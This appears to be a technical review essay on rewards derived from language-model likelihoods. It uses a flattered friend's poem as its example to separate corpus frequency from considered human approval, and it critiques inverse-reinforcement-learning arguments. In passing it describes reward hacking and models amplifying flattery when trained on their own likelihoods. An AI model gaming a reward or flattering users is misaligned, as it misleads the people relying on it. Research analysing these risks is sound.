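# Rewards derived from imitation: what a corpus predicts and what people would endorse

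## Background: what people write, what they do and what they approve of

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers build one by fitting it to a corpus, a very large body of text that people mostly wrote for other purposes. They can then score responses by how probable the model finds them, and use those scores to judge other outputs or to train a model. Such a score is an imitation-derived reward, because it comes from a system that learned to imitate human text, without anyone having to say which responses they prefer. A high score might mean that people commonly write such a response, or that they would approve of it after some thought. The two can differ even in quite ordinary situations.

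### A friend's poem

Suppose a friend shows you a poor poem she has written and asks what you think. You could tell her it is poor, tell her it is wonderful, or say something true and gentle ("I liked the image in the second verse, but I lost the thread after that"). Most people flatter, at least a little. But if you asked them on another day how a good friend behaves, many would choose the gentle truth.

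Psychologists Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) use almost exactly this case in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*. Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, "How was my poem?" They treat Ann's reply as a compromise between informing Bob, being kind to him and looking good herself. Asked what Ann would say about a bad poem if she wanted to be both kind and informative, participants tended to choose phrases like "It wasn't terrible", which spare Bob's feelings but still let him guess that the poem was bad. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) later tested language models on the same kind of scene.

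There is experimental evidence that people flatter. In *Truth and Investment*, DePaulo and Bell (1996) asked 94 students to pick out paintings they liked and disliked. The students learned only after choosing that they would discuss the paintings with an art student, who then claimed some of them as her own work or her favourites. She did not hear a fully honest opinion of the paintings she cared about in any condition, even when the experimenters had explicitly asked for honesty. The participants told some outright lies, but more often they avoided giving a verdict and mentioned many merits, leaving her to infer that they liked the painting.

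Whether people approve of a lie depends on the circumstances and on what they are asked. *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy* (Jensen, Levine and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier figures from Levine on when people think a lie is justified. When the truth would hurt at once but prove useful later, 89.1% judged telling it more ethical than lying. When it would hurt and be of no use, 66.7% thought the lie more moral. So "kind honesty is better" fits a friend who plans to revise the poem, but probably not one who read it aloud at a funeral yesterday. In two studies in *Selective (dis)honesty* (Cantarero and Białek, 2025), participants rated a person who gave overly positive feedback on poor work as more moral than one who told the truth, but preferred the truthful person as a source of feedback for themselves and others. Anyone measuring approval has to decide which of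 these judgements to count.

### Three quantities

People who talk about "human preferences" often conflate three quantities, which the example of the poem helps to distinguish. The first is how often people write a given response. For example, among texts in which someone asks about their poem, it is the share in which the reply is "It's wonderful". The second is how often people give that response in life, mostly in conversations that nobody records. The third is how far people approve of the response after thinking about it.

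What people write differs from what they do because a corpus is a poor record of conduct. Most flattery is spoken and never written down. Writing about poems includes reviews, workshop critiques by strangers and dialogue in novels, and there is no reason to expect these to match what friends say to each other. The written record could overstate or understate flattery, and we can't tell which by reasoning alone.

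Social psychologists distinguish between what most people do and what most people approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, call the first the descriptive norm and the second the injunctive norm, which are the standard terms. They warn that the two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of. The same overlap makes an imitation-derived reward hard to interpret. For many prompts, the common response is also the approved one (a correct capital city, a civil reply to a civil question), so we can test which one the reward follows only with cases like the poem, where the two differ.

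Considered approval here means what a person would endorse when informed and given time to reflect, as opposed to what they do or click. This is a working definition, and philosophers disagree about what the reflection has to involve. It differs from an injunctive norm, which concerns the approval of a group. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, give the example of a vegan choosing between a $5 steak and a $10 vegan meal. She may well believe that most people would find the steak more appropriate, but she buys the vegan meal because she thinks eating meat is wrong. Capraro and colleagues call her own standard a personal norm. Considered approval is closest to that, but it also requires that the person be informed and have time to reflect.

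In an experiment that Capraro and colleagues describe, Krupka and Weber asked people to rate how socially appropriate each available action was, and rewarded them for matching the most common answer. This is a sensible way to find an injunctive norm, but the vegan's dinner companions could learn nothing from it about what she endorses. Considered approval belongs to particular people, who may still disagree after any amount of reflection, so a single "approval score" for a response doesn't specify whose approval it measures.

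### How a language model comes to score text

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It is trained on a corpus by next-token prediction, in which an algorithm goes through the text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, note that this is a case of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a system copies what a demonstrator did in each situation. The demonstrators here are the people who wrote the corpus, and the procedure treats a sentence the same way whether its author stood by it or regretted it.

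The likelihood of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its likelihood is 0.01. These products become tiny for longer replies, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probability of this reply is about −4.6, and values closer to zero mean a more probable reply.

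A likelihood is the probability of an exact string of words, not of the opinion those words express. *RLPR* (2025), a paper on rewards for reasoning, gives the example of a three-token answer. If the first token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product becomes five times larger, and swapping one synonym for another can cause such a change. "Your poem is lovely" and "Your poem is delightful" are equally flattering, but their likelihoods may differ greatly.

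A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a corpus. Developers rarely release one as a finished assistant. They train it further on demonstrations of good answers, human preferences or other rewards, which produces a post-trained model. A post-trained model's probabilities already reflect somebody's decisions about what a good response looks like, so if they match what people approve of, imitation of the corpus may not be the reason.

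Much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward responses become more probable. The usual source of the number is a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's choices. An annotator, typically a paid rater, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give each response a score $r$ such that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

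$$P(\text{annotator picks A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of two points predicts that A wins about 88% of the time. During reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without it, training can produce responses that score well but aren't good, which is called reward hacking.

An annotator's preference does not count as approval either. An annotator comparing a warm reply about a stranger's poem with a candid one decides quickly, has no friendship at stake and never learns whether the candid reply helped. A reward built from such choices is another proxy for approval. If it conflicts with a reward derived from imitation, the conflict alone does not show which is closer to what people would endorse.

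### Response likelihood and verdict probability

The same model can score "It's wonderful" in two ways. The response likelihood is the probability the model gives to "It's wonderful" as the reply to the friend's question. The verdict probability is the probability the model gives to an approving judgement of that reply, measured as the probability that "Yes" is the next word after the whole exchange and a question such as "Was that a good thing to say?"

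Li and colleagues observe that a response that occurs often in the training data will get a higher likelihood and therefore a higher reward. They also describe an existing method that appends "Is the answer correct?" to a question and its answer, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. They treat this as a special case of the same formula, which is mathematically correct because both scores are probabilities of some text given earlier text. But the first score is the probability of the response itself, while the second is the probability of a favorable opinion of that response.

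A corpus contains many examples of both behavior and judgments about it. It has scenes in which one character praises another's bad poem, and it has advice columns, forum threads and narrators' asides about whether such praise is kind. A model that fits all of this well could assign a high probability to "It's wonderful" as a reply to the poet and a low probability to "Yes" as an answer to whether that reply is kind. The two predictions would not conflict, because people do one thing and write another about it.

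Response likelihood may measure behaviour, but verdict probability does not necessarily measure considered approval, because people also have habits when they pass judgement in writing. Jensen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that most people lie frequently and hold nuanced views of honesty in private, but tend to take absolute positions in public. If the same holds for what they post, written verdicts on white lies will be sterner than the writers' own opinions, and a model that predicts those verdicts accurately will reproduce the sternness. Verdicts also depend on how the question is worded, since flattery does well on "Was that kind?" and badly on "Was that honest?" A verdict probability is still a prediction about approval, unlike a response likelihood, but how closely it matches what people would endorse on reflection is an empirical question.

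### Why the question matters in practice

Preference labels are slow and expensive to collect, and since 2025 researchers have proposed several methods that don't need them. Li and colleagues compute what they call an endogenous reward from a language model's own logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) gives one model's responses a higher reward when a second model assigns them a higher probability. Its training runs use the prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, but not its preference annotations. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists other sources of reward that need no preference labels: the majority vote among a model's own answers, the model's confidence, the entropy of its predictions (how widely they spread over the possible tokens), and the model's judgements of its own responses.

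These methods do not all raise the same worry. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates rewards that need no correct answer from rewards that use the probability of a known correct answer. The method in *RLPR* is of the second kind, since it rewards a chain of reasoning for making a reference answer more probable. What counts as right therefore comes from a person or a dataset, and the model's probabilities only measure progress towards it. Without a reference answer, the probabilities also have to determine what counts as right.

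Much of the work on such rewards concerns reasoning problems, where mistakes are eventually found. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* notes that training without labels can lose the correct answer when the consensus among a model's outputs is wrong. In mathematics, someone can discover this by checking the answers against a key. If training pushed a model towards the most common reply to a friend's poem, its reward would go up whether or not anyone, on reflection, wanted to hear that reply. Because there is no answer key for such replies, finding out would mean asking people.

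## How a next-token predictor is turned into a reward

Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on people's writing already contains their preferences, and that a short calculation on the model's logits recovers them. If so, nobody would need to ask people about such replies. The calculation is correct, but the argument depends mostly on an assumption about the people who wrote the corpus.

### Writing as a series of choices

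Reinforcement learning represents an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward for each action. Li and colleagues describe text generation this way. The state $s_h$ at step $h$ is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action $a_h$ is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added, so the transition involves no chance. A language model is a policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A finished response $\tau$ is a sequence of $H$ such actions.

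In reinforcement learning, a designer usually supplies the reward and an algorithm finds a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Here the behaviour is the corpus, and the unknown reward is whatever people were pursuing when they wrote it.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes every action optimal, for instance. Li and colleagues therefore use maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the agent pursues reward but also gets a bonus, $\alpha$ times the entropy of its choices, for keeping them varied. The best policy for such an agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

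$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\alpha)}$$

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for token $a$ plus the rewards and bonuses the agent can expect afterwards. The agent nearly always takes the best option when $\alpha$ is close to zero, and its choices spread out as $\alpha$ grows.

To find the reward, maximum-entropy IRL sets up a contest between the authors, whose policy is $\pi^E$ (E for "expert", the field's word for whoever supplied the behaviour), and the strongest possible competitor:

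$$\max_r\min_\pi\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_h r(s_h,a_h)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h r(s_h,a_h)+\alpha\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_h))\Big]\right)$$

For each candidate reward $r$, the inner step finds the policy that gets the most reward. The outer step then picks the $r$ under which the corpus's authors do best relative to that policy.

### Why next-token training solves the same problem

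Running this contest directly would be expensive, because every candidate reward needs its own round of reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues avoid that with a shortcut from *IQ-Learn* (2021), which shows that for a fixed policy each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function. One can therefore search over Q-functions instead. Define the soft value of a state as

$$V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$$

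This is what the agent can expect from $s$ onwards. A token's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, so the reward is

$$r(s_h,a_h)=Q(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1})$$

The name for this step from Q-values back to rewards is the inverse soft Bellman operator. The competitor's best possible return is simply the value of the prompt, $V(s_1)$. Substituting both into the contest and collecting the value terms leaves, for a corpus of $n$ texts,

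$$\max_Q\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[Q(s_h^i,a_h^i)-V(s_h^i)\right]$$

Taking the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula gives $\alpha\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. So the bracket is $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the token the author wrote. Maximising the sum therefore makes the corpus as probable as possible, which is also the objective of next-token training.

A language model also turns its logits into probabilities with that exponential formula, so its logits can serve as Q-values with no further training (Li and colleagues' Proposition 1). The logits are one of many possible sets of Q-values, because adding 5 to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged.

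Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, had already noted this free parameter and shown a closely related result, that the logits of any language model are optimal Q-values for some reward. This holds even for a model trained on spam or one with random weights. They use preference data for the further task of making that reward agree with human preferences.

### What remains after adding up the tokens

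With logits in place of Q-values, the endogenous reward for one token is

$$\hat r(s_h,a_h)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(a_h|s_h)+V(s_h)-V(s_{h+1})$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. Take the three-token reply with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, set $\alpha=1$, and invent some state values:

| Token | Log-probability | Value before | Value after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.69 | 3 | 5 | −2.69 |
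| Second | −1.61 | 5 | 1 | 2.39 |
| Third | −2.30 | 1 | 0 | −1.30 |

The second token looks excellent and the first looks bad, but only because of the invented values. In the total, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the last token is zero because nothing remains to earn. The rewards add up to −1.6, which is the reply's log-probability of −4.6 plus the prompt's value of 3. For any response,

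$$\hat r(\tau)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(\tau|s_1)+V(s_1)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of any comparison between two replies to that prompt. Ranking replies by endogenous reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by response likelihood.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues weight this sum toward earlier tokens, because earlier tokens influence later ones. They multiply the reward of the $h$-th token by $0.95^{h-1}$ (on one benchmark by $0.93^{h-1}$, with a floor of 0.03). With the first weighting, the hundredth token counts for about 0.6% as much as the first. Unequal weights also stop the intermediate values from cancelling, so the score depends partly on the free parameter in the logits, which next-token training does not fix. The experiments are therefore a rather indirect test of the theory.

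### Theorem 1 and its premise

Li and colleagues accept that nobody could recover the true reward $r^\star$ exactly, even with perfect knowledge of how the authors write. Their Theorem 1 is about comparisons instead. Take two responses to the same prompt and convert the gap between their rewards into a probability of preference, using the formula that reward models use (researchers call it the Bradley-Terry model). Do this once with the true reward and once with the endogenous reward. The theorem limits how far apart the two probabilities can be:

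$$\left|P_{r^\star}(\tau\succ\tau')-P_{\hat r}(\tau\succ\tau')\right|\le\frac{\alpha H}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap, over all contexts and tokens, between the log-probabilities under the authors' policy and under the model. The result follows because errors in the two responses' log-probabilities can shift the reward gap by at most $2\alpha H\varepsilon$, and the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve never exceeds ¼.

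This bound is a weak guarantee in practice. With $\alpha=1$ and responses of 100 tokens, a model whose probabilities are within about 1% of the authors' for every token in every context could still be off by 0.5. If the model misjudges even one rare token by a factor of 2.7, $\varepsilon$ equals 1 and the bound exceeds any possible error. If the model is perfect, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the endogenous reward reproduces the true preference probabilities exactly, without anyone having to collect preference data.

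The link between frequency and preference comes from the theorem's premise, and the algebra only preserves it. The premise is that the authors' policy is entropy-regularised optimal for the true reward $r^\star$. In other words, the authors are Boltzmann-rational in pursuing $r^\star$, so they write better responses more often, and the log of a response's frequency rises in step with its reward. If that is true of them, anyone can recover their preferences by taking the logarithms of the frequencies.

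The premise would assume almost nothing if it only required the corpus's authors to be optimal for some reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every policy that gives each action some chance is entropy-regularised optimal for infinitely many rewards, one for each way of assigning values to states. They explain this by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because its probabilities must sum to one in each state. That leaves $n$ numbers free.

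*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the demonstrators' policy by maximum likelihood, which is behaviour cloning, and then computes a reward from it. Many rewards are compatible with the same policy, so the paper uses a least-squares rule to choose one. The computation uses the estimated policy, the rules of the environment and the least-squares rule, none of which contains information about whether the demonstrators approved of what they did.

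If habitual liars had written the whole corpus, every step of the derivation would still be valid, and the resulting reward would favour lies. The premise is an empirical claim only if we can identify $r^\star$ independently, for example as what the authors would endorse on reflection. The claim is then that people mostly do what they endorse and depart from it only through random noise. Behaviour alone can't confirm this, since a different goal and a systematic error can produce the same choices.

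*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the assumptions behind the endogenous reward. This assumption is reasonable when a skilled operator guides a robot arm, but much less obviously true of text from a forum.

### The friend's poem in numbers

Suppose that a model gives three replies to the friend who wrote the poor poem: flattery with probability 0.70, kind honesty with 0.25 and cruelty with 0.05. The numbers are invented, and the model matches its corpus perfectly. With $\alpha=1$, and leaving out the term for the prompt, the rewards are −0.36, −1.39 and −3.00. Flattery leads honesty by 1.03, so the Bradley-Terry probability that flattery is "preferred" is

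$$\frac{e^{-0.36}}{e^{-0.36}+e^{-1.39}}=\frac{0.70}{0.70+0.25}=0.74$$

The exponentials cancel the logarithms, leaving only the frequency ratio. Changing $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens the preference (0.89 at $\alpha=2$, 0.63 at $\alpha=0.5$), but no positive value makes honesty the preferred option.

Now suppose that a survey, also invented, asks the same people which reply they would endorse after thinking about it.

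| | Replies in the corpus | Endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 70% | 20% |
| Kind honesty | 25% | 75% |
| Cruelty | 5% | 5% |
| Flattery's share against honesty | 0.74 | 0.21 |

Both columns can be true of the same people. Theorem 1 would then still be true, but it would not apply, because these people are not optimal for what they endorse. I think 0.74 often does reflect a real motive, since a friend facing the poet may want to avoid hurting her more than he wants to be candid, but that motive is different from considered approval.

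*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it half the time. If a corpus contained the misconception and the truth equally often, in equally probable wordings, the two would have equal endogenous rewards.

The poem example also ignores that real replies can be worded in different ways. Suppose the 0.70 for flattery is split evenly over fourteen phrasings and the 0.25 for honesty over two. Each flattering sentence now has probability 0.05 and each honest one 0.125, so an honest sentence gets 0.71 when compared with a flattering one. The reward now favours the reply people endorse, but only because flatterers vary their wording more.

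### Rewards that compare two models

Another family of rewards uses two models. A log-ratio reward is the log of the probability one model gives a response divided by the probability another model gives it. It comes from reinforcement learning on a reward $r$ with the usual drift penalty, which has weight $\beta$ and measures distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues start from the known solution for a prompt $x$ and response $y$,

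$$\pi_r(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. They then solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Again, the last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which builds on this, developers train the first model on annotators' choices. The log-ratio then measures annotator preference, so it isn't an imitation-derived reward.

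But the formula also works for models that were never trained on preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, one can treat any model as the result of training any other on the reward defined by their log-ratio. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on how the two models came to differ. If the difference is extra training on legal documents, a high score means that a response resembles legal documents.

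Suppose developers train the poem model further on discussions from writing workshops, and the probability of flattery falls from 0.70 to 0.50 while that of honesty rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Flattery is still the more likely reply, but its log-ratio is −0.34 and honesty's is 0.59, so with $\beta=1$ honesty wins the comparison with probability 0.72. Because a log-ratio measures the change in a reply's probability, a reply can have the higher log-ratio and still be uncommon.

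In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used preference pairs to train a log-ratio reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On unseen networks, the model ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time, but it did not produce a single valid route when it had to generate them itself. Training had made valid routes more probable than they were under the reference model, but they were still very improbable.

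Log-ratios also have technical weaknesses. Razin and colleagues show that these reward models depend heavily on the particular tokens in a response, so raising the reward for one response can leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. Christian and colleagues found that raw log-ratios can give extreme scores to junk tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, far above honesty's 0.59, although both models would almost never write that token. They correct for this by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities.

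Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, apply both ideas to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers continue next-token training on prompts paired with good answers. They prove that fine-tuning, like next-token training in general, solves a form of the IQ-Learn problem. It therefore yields a dense reward, which scores each token separately. Raw log-probabilities would favour short answers, because every extra token adds a number that is zero or negative. So they subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

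$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a|s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a|s)$$

One such reward scores a token by how much more probable the second half of fine-tuning made it. One example uses a pay problem where overtime earns 1.2 times the normal rate. When the solution is altered to multiply by 2.2 instead, the reward drops at the wrong digit and changes little at most other tokens. This single example is some evidence that the score can pick out a mistake as well as an unusual style.

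The fine-tuning data were 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a dataset of demonstrations written by language models. The "expert" is therefore another model, and a high reward means that an answer looks like something that model would have written. *Beyond Imitation* also proves that, under a condition on how the method regularises rewards, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. But the error in the reward is measured against the reward that explains the demonstrations, so the theorem doesn't show whether the demonstrations were any good.

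### Asking for a verdict

To fit verdict probability into their formula, Li and colleagues treat the question $x$, the answer $y$ and the judging question $P$ together as the starting state, and "Yes" as a one-token response. The reward is then $\alpha\log\hat\pi(\text{Yes}|x,y,P)$, and they conclude that Proposition 1 also justifies this method.

Theorem 1 only compares two continuations of the same prompt. Here those continuations are "Yes" and "No", both following the same answer. To compare two answers, developers have to compare "Yes" after one answer with "Yes" after the other. The theorem doesn't cover that comparison. The starting state now includes the answer, so the term $V(s_1)$, which Li and colleagues leave out here, no longer cancels.

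The premise also changes: it has to hold for people replying to poets if the score is response likelihood, and for people judging such replies if the score is verdict probability. The two scores can therefore favour different replies. Razin and colleagues class the "Yes" method with explicit reward models rather than with log-ratios.

Li and colleagues use the verdict method as a baseline, with a prompt that defines a good response as one that follows the instruction, addresses the query and is accurate and helpful. Those standards come from the people who wrote the prompt. *TOPReward* (2026) applies the method to robots. It gives a model that processes video and text a recording and a statement that the recording shows a robot completing a given task. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "True". This verdict concerns whether the robot completed the task, which someone can check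 by watching the video, and doesn't involve anyone's approval.

Developers can also change the criterion without asking for a verdict, by adding an instruction such as "Reply as a friend who wants her to improve" before the poet's question. Li and colleagues see this as a major advantage of their reward over a fixed reward model. The score is still the likelihood of a response, but it now depends on how replies to that instruction normally read. It comes closer to measuring approval only to the extent that the instruction describes what people approve of and the texts the model learned from follow such instructions well.

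### When demonstrations deserve imitation

The endogenous reward is most defensible when the corpus has been selected for quality. Fine-tuning data, which Li and colleagues describe as smaller collections of high-quality human responses, come closest to this. If editors kept mostly kind, honest replies to poets, so that 78% were honest and 20% were flattery, the frequency ratio would give honesty about 0.80. The premise would then be roughly true because of the editors' selection. Li and colleagues also suggest that developers could add existing preference data to pretraining or fine-tuning to strengthen the reward inside the model.

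This seems to me a good argument for curated data. It also means that the approval reflected in the reward comes from the editors' choices. For their main comparison of reward methods, Li and colleagues took the logits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model rather than a base model.

Uncurated text is probably somewhat selected too, since people revise what they write and usually try to get facts right. When a question has one right answer and mistakes are spread over many wrong ones, the most frequent answer may well be correct. Reasoning is a harder case. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the derivation but argues that the resulting reward has a "mimetic bias", because it measures how probable a step is instead of whether it follows from the previous ones. Part of the paper's remedy is to sample several chains of reasoning and keep those that pass a check at the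 end.

Li and colleagues warn that training a model on its own endogenous reward could amplify biases it absorbed from its training data, and that the model could earn reward for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful. The DPO formula shows how this would happen with the poem. If the reward is the model's own log-probability and the same model is the reference, then with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the trained policy is proportional to the square of the original probabilities, so flattery rises from 70% to 88% and honesty falls from 25% to 11%. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the value Li and colleagues used in their mathematics training, the trained model would choose flattery practically every time.

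They also prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward improves the worst-case guarantee relative to the true reward, but that proof has the same premise as Theorem 1. To limit the amplification, they suggest keeping the endogenous reward as the main signal and adding occasional high-quality feedback from people or a rule-based system.

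## What behaviour alone can reveal about what people want

Li and colleagues can infer preferences from a corpus only because they assume that the people who wrote it are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they write better responses more often. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have tried several such assumptions. They always need one, because a person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

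How much a wrong assumption matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two purposes. Someone who wants a machine to drive like a skilled driver can use any reward that reproduces the driving, even one the driver never cared about, but someone who wants to know what the driver cares about needs the right reward. A language model learns from its corpus for the first purpose, while a reward derived from that imitation is used for the second.

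### From perfect agents to biased ones

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from the simplest assumption, that the observed behaviour is optimal. They worked out which rewards would make a given policy optimal and found many. To choose among them, they suggested heuristics that favour the reward under which the observed policy outperforms worse ones by the widest margin.

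The assumption that people choose optimally fits text badly, because an optimal agent varies its choices only between equally good options. The poet's friends mostly flatter, are sometimes kindly honest and are occasionally cruel, so an observer who assumes they are optimal must conclude that they value all three replies equally.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for imperfect behaviour by making the probability of a whole course of action proportional to the exponential of its reward. They collected GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and fitted a single reward to them, based on features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips left out of the training data, their model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72.4% for the fastest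 route. Their method also ensures that the fitted policy does as well as the drivers did, whatever weights the drivers gave to those features, so it can predict routes well without finding the right weights.

Even the exact form of the noise in people's choices affects what an observer infers. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. If drivers choose between whole routes, each route gets a third of the traffic. If they choose one turn at a time, judging each turn by the best route it leads to, the route with its own first turn gets half the traffic and the other two get a quarter each. An observer who expected the first pattern and saw the second would wrongly conclude that the separate route was better by log 2, or about 0.69.

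A model that treats mistakes as random noise can't account for a mistake that someone makes every day. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of a person who smokes daily while wishing to quit. A model could predict her smoking well and still be wrong about what she values. They therefore include specific biases in their model of the person. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is.

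This discounting can explain why the friend flatters. Suppose $k=1$, flattery brings him 6 units of relief at once, and honesty brings him 10 units one step later, when the poem improves. Facing the poet, he compares 6 with 10/2 = 5 and flatters. One step earlier, he would have compared 6/2 = 3 with 10/3 ≈ 3.3 and planned to be honest. An observer who knew about the discounting could work out that he values honesty more, even though he flatters every time.

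Evans and colleagues tested this kind of inference on an imaginary person looking for lunch, who ends up at a donut store on two trips and at a vegetarian cafe on one. On the cafe trip he takes a longer route that avoids passing the donut store. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the cafe, while a model without time inconsistency inferred that he prefers donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought he prefers the cafe, give or take seven points. This suggests that people don't simply count choices, but because both figures are close to an even split, it is weaker evidence that they agree on what to do instead.

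False beliefs also make it harder to infer what people want from what they do. In another of these episodes, some participants guessed that the person had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Similarly, a friend who calls a bad poem wonderful may be flattering the poet or may have poor taste.

Economists have studied the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behaviour as the result of a reward, a discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to. The relative probability of two actions reveals only the gap between their Q-values, and many combinations of the three produce the same gap. Researchers can recover the beliefs if they already know the reward, for example when a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. If they don't know the reward, they need further assumptions, such as that people's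 beliefs are accurate.

Recent work weakens the assumption of rationality without removing it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still learning to act well. They assume either that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that on average it eventually does about as well as the best fixed strategy, or that its behaviour converges to a Boltzmann-rational policy. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others. A beginner's clumsy replies to poets would fit these assumptions if he gets better at pursuing the same goal, but a lifelong flatterer would still look like someone who wants to flatter.

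### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They describe a person by two things, a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's reasoning, skill and bias. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and looks for pairs that satisfy

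$$p(R)=\pi$$

By their Theorem 1, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into $\pi$. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward unless the observer first rules out some planners.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any policy. Here they are for a friend who always flatters:

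| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Indifferent: returns the same policy for every reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates flattery and always does what he hates |

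They call these pairs degenerate. Each one copies the policy into the reward or the planner, and none of them allows for an ordinary mistake. Most people would give a more reasonable explanation, perhaps that the friend wants her to write better poems but can't bear an awkward silence. But the same behaviour also fits the opposite explanation, that the friend wants her poems to get worse and is systematically bad at making that happen. If $-p$ is the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative, then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same policy as $p$ applied to $R$.

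The endogenous reward is a noisy version of the first pair in the table. Like that pair, it can fit any policy, so its perfect fit is no evidence that the authors wanted what they wrote.

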